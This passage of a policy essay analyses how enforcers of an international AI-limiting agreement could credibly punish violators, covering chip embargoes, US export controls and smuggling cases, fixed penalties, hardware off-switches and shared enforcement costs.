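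When enforcers punish a state that is easy to punish, a major power learns little about whether they would punish it too. Suppose the major power does not know how much the enforcers would sacrifice for the agreement, and considers four limits equally likely: $0.1 billion a year, $1 billion, $10 billion and $150 billion. Only enforcers with the highest limit would punish a major power, so it puts its chance of being punished at 25 per cent. If they punish a small state at a loss of $0.2 billion, it can rule out the lowest limit, and the chance rises to 33 per cent. If they instead punish a middling state at a loss of $5 billion, it can rule out the two lowest limits, and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

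In these figures, the enforcers' willingness to sacrifice is the same in both cases, but they might fear a major power's cluster more. A small state with 2,000 chips and no way to buy more may never get near superintelligence, whereas a major power could add hundreds of thousands. If the enforcers believe that a successful project would endanger their survival, they may think stopping it is worth $100 billion a year. Press would expect the major power to consider how threatened the enforcers feel by its project and to give less weight to the earlier case.

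The major power can still learn something about the enforcers' interests from the first punishment. Many governments might have assumed that the limits were symbolic and that nobody would object to 2,000 chips. A government that imposes an embargo over them evidently takes undeclared clusters seriously. But it may do so only when enforcement requires little sacrifice, and greater danger also gives the enforcers more reason to fear a confrontation. Leaders who are afraid of superintelligence may be just as afraid of the war that trying to stop it could start.

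Other small states can more easily infer how they would be treated. They buy chips from the same sellers, who would lose just as little business by cutting them off, so they can expect the same embargo. A state with a powerful patron might expect more lenient treatment, as some IMF borrowers could, and so might a state that provides something the enforcers need, such as a site for a military base.

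Small states would not necessarily become bolder if the enforcers then spared the major power, since they would be as easy to embargo as before. Punishing the major power could weaken the threat against small states more than sparing it would. A chip embargo depends heavily on the absence of another seller, and if the major power left the agreement and kept making chips, it could supply every state the enforcers had cut off. The enforcers might therefore spare it to keep it from becoming that seller. This is Treisman's argument for appeasement, applied to chips instead of troops.

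### What an embargo on the small state could achieve

Even if the major power drew no conclusions about resolve, the embargo could make cheating harder. A government that wanted to hide a training run from inspectors at home might rent computing power in a small foreign country, perhaps through a private company. If host countries learned that a single undeclared cluster could end their supply of chips, fewer would take such a customer. The major power would then have to build at home, where a large project is hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, and that one with more than 100,000 would be difficult to miss because of its size and electricity use.

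Closing these routes would restrain a major power by removing an opportunity, without making it more afraid of the enforcers. Closing them would matter most to a country that depends on foreign chips. The major power in the example makes its own, so it would lose only a place to hide violations.

The case would also show that a cluster of 2,000 chips can be found, even though it is too small to stand out in satellite pictures. How much this worries a major power would depend on how the cluster was found. If the seller's records exposed it, a country that makes its own chips can avoid leaving such records. The major power would have more reason to worry if a technician informed on the project, although it may also be better at watching its own staff. Publishing the evidence would make detection more believable, but it would also show future violators what to avoid. The enforcers could publish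 the finding and keep the method secret, though some observers would remain unconvinced.

A first case could also settle arguments about what the rules mean. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. The small state might claim that it had 130 separate clusters of about 15 chips, each below the limit. If the enforcers rejected that defence, a major power could not easily use it later. But the major power could still refuse to accept a ruling against it, and under MIRI's draft the United States or China could prevent the Council from ruling at all. The EU's finance ministers spared France and Germany despite a clear precedent.

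None of this would show that the enforcers would give up $100 billion, even if they had gathered the evidence well and argued the law carefully.

### Smugglers, host countries and chip sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has punished people who evaded the restrictions. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people in California with shipping chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. On 8 December it announced that it had shut down a larger network, which had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and officials had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

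On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such sales by default and began to consider them case by case. Although a dealer in Texas could conclude from all this that smuggling was dangerous, an official in Beijing could conclude that a big enough customer may get the rule changed.

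The change had other motives besides fear of China. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would stay dependent on them and have less reason to improve their own chips. They may be wrong, but their argument is about what serves American interests, so the decision is weak evidence that the United States lacked the resolve to defend its earlier policy.

On 16 November 2026 Washington announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, and it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Trump had put off tougher limits on chips for China itself. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he said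 he didn't think you would want to "insult China just before you get there".

This looks like a government being tough on weak hosts while being lenient with the major power behind them. But the rule also shows that acting against a weak host can be riskier than it appears. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China could act on that threat because its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, and a wider trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts worried the chip curbs could strain improving relations.

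A host country that serves a major power is therefore harder to punish than the small state in the example. If the United States keeps the rule despite Chinese retaliation, China will learn more about American resolve than from any number of smuggling cases, but dropping the rule to save the truce would show China that it can protect its hosts. Officials have given mixed signals about what comes next. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, while Trump suggested that it might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

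The comparison is limited because export controls differ from an international agreement. China never promised not to buy American chips, so a licence to sell them does not pardon a violation. The defendants in the smuggling cases are people and companies under American criminal law. The five host countries are not accused of breaking a rule either, and the licence requirement is a precaution against what Chinese customers might do there. Leniency towards China also earns the United States money through chip sales, whereas sparing a major power under an agreement to limit AI would avoid a loss but leave the enforcers exposed to whatever that power was building.

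The controls do offer a fair test of the narrower claim that acting against intermediaries closes routes. Both the 2025 prosecutions and the 2026 rule involve Singapore and Malaysia, which suggests that prosecuting individual dealers had not convinced officials that those routes were closed. But renting chips in a foreign data centre is a different route from smuggling them into China, so buyers may have switched methods because smuggling had become riskier.

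### Fixing the penalty in advance

The simplest remedy for selective enforcement is to specify the penalty in the agreement. MIRI's draft lists what the Council may do to a violator but lets the Council choose. A stricter text could require every member to stop selling chips, for a stated period, to any state with an undeclared cluster. Small states would have less reason to think the enforcers had singled them out, and a government that wanted to spare a major power would have to break the agreement openly.

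Carrying out a fixed penalty is weak evidence of resolve, because soft enforcers would do it too. If a major power were sure the enforcers would follow the rule, it wouldn't need to know how tough they were, but it is hard to make a major power sure of that. The EU, for example, wrote fines into its deficit rules and then waived them. Members of an AI agreement might similarly apply the fixed penalties to small states but make an exception for the first large one.

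The same penalty also affects countries unequally. An embargo on chips could cripple a small country's AI industry but have little effect on a country that makes its own. Negotiators could instead base penalties on how much they would hurt the violator, such as a tariff that rises with the size of its economy, but this would make punishing a major power even more expensive for the enforcers and might keep that power from signing.

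### Triggers that do not wait for a decision

Hardware could take some of the decision away from governments. Scher and colleagues mention two devices as options but leave them out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side permanently shut down the other's. Or manufacturers could build locks into all new AI chips, so that the chips worked only while several governments continued to approve them. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss jointly controlled off-switches.

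The two devices would create different incentives. If Washington shut down Chinese clusters, Beijing could shut down American ones the same day, so each side would have to risk its own AI industry to punish the other. With renewable approval, a government would punish by doing nothing, which reverses the usual politics of sanctions. A major power that wanted to escape punishment would have to persuade the other governments to renew its approval, and an official afraid to start a confrontation could let the approval lapse.

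Both devices need the major power's consent beforehand, because that power would have to let foreigners put locks in its chips. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor chip factories, since a country that makes its own chips could otherwise leave the locks out. The technology isn't ready either. They warn that owners could probably bypass the security in current chips, and cite an estimate that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop.

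False alarms are another problem. Mistakenly disabling a small country's only large cluster would cause a scandal, while the same mistake in a major power could cause a military crisis. Negotiators would probably demand stronger evidence before a trigger could act on a major power, and someone would have to judge whether the evidence was strong enough, which would reintroduce discretion. The major power might also retaliate by withholding minerals, which chip locks cannot prevent.

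### Sharing the losses

The enforcers could make punishment of a major power more believable by dividing the losses. If punishment caused the $100 billion loss in the example and five enforcers each valued deterrence at $30 billion a year, none would punish the major power alone. If they split the loss equally, each would lose $20 billion, and all five would have a reason to go ahead.

The losses won't fall equally on the enforcing countries, because a major power can aim its retaliation at one of them, for instance by refusing minerals to the country with the largest chip factories. To even out the losses, the others would have to compensate that country. The United States arranged something somewhat similar after the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990. It organised a group of donors, including some of the richest countries in the world, to help Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which had suffered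 losses because they were close to Iraq and traded with it. Donors would be harder to find for a confrontation with one of the two largest economies.

The major power could also offer individual enforcers a private deal. If one of the five dropped out and the total stayed the same, the remaining four would pay $25 billion each, still less than the $30 billion that deterrence is worth to them. If a second left, the other three would have to pay $33 billion each and would do better to give up, so the major power only needs to buy off two of the five. Each enforcer also has a reason to accept, because it gains from deterrence whether or not it pays.

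A fund that members paid into before any violation would help, since a government that withdrew could not take its money back. The MIRI draft has Council members pay for the coalition's ordinary budget, such as inspectors and administration. A fund that could cover losses from a trade war would have to be much larger than that budget, and its two largest contributors might be the countries it was meant to restrain.

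### Choosing an early case that hurts

Since punishing an easy target shows little about resolve, the enforcers might look for a harder one early on, such as a mid-sized economy that buys a lot of chips, or a close ally. In the earlier calculation, punishing a middling state raised the major power's estimate about three times as much as the embargo on the small one did.

The enforcers cannot count on a mid-sized state to commit a violation when they need to show resolve. If they punished a mid-sized violator more harshly than the offence deserved to impress others, every member would have reason to wonder whether it was next. They would also use up money and political support while the agreement was new and its members were still deciding whether to trust it. They might also choose a hard case and then back down, which would confirm the major power's suspicion that they lacked resolve.

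Each enforcer could accept a visible loss with less danger by starting with its own companies. The United States could close an undeclared cluster belonging to a large American developer, and China could do the same to a Chinese one. The owners would complain loudly and the lost business could run to billions of dollars, but no foreign government would retaliate. The American chip rule of November 2026, by contrast, exempted companies with headquarters in the United States. Punishing its own companies would show that a government valued the agreement more than its own industry's profits. It would be weaker evidence that the government would stand up to another major power, whose retaliation could reach far beyond the AI industry.
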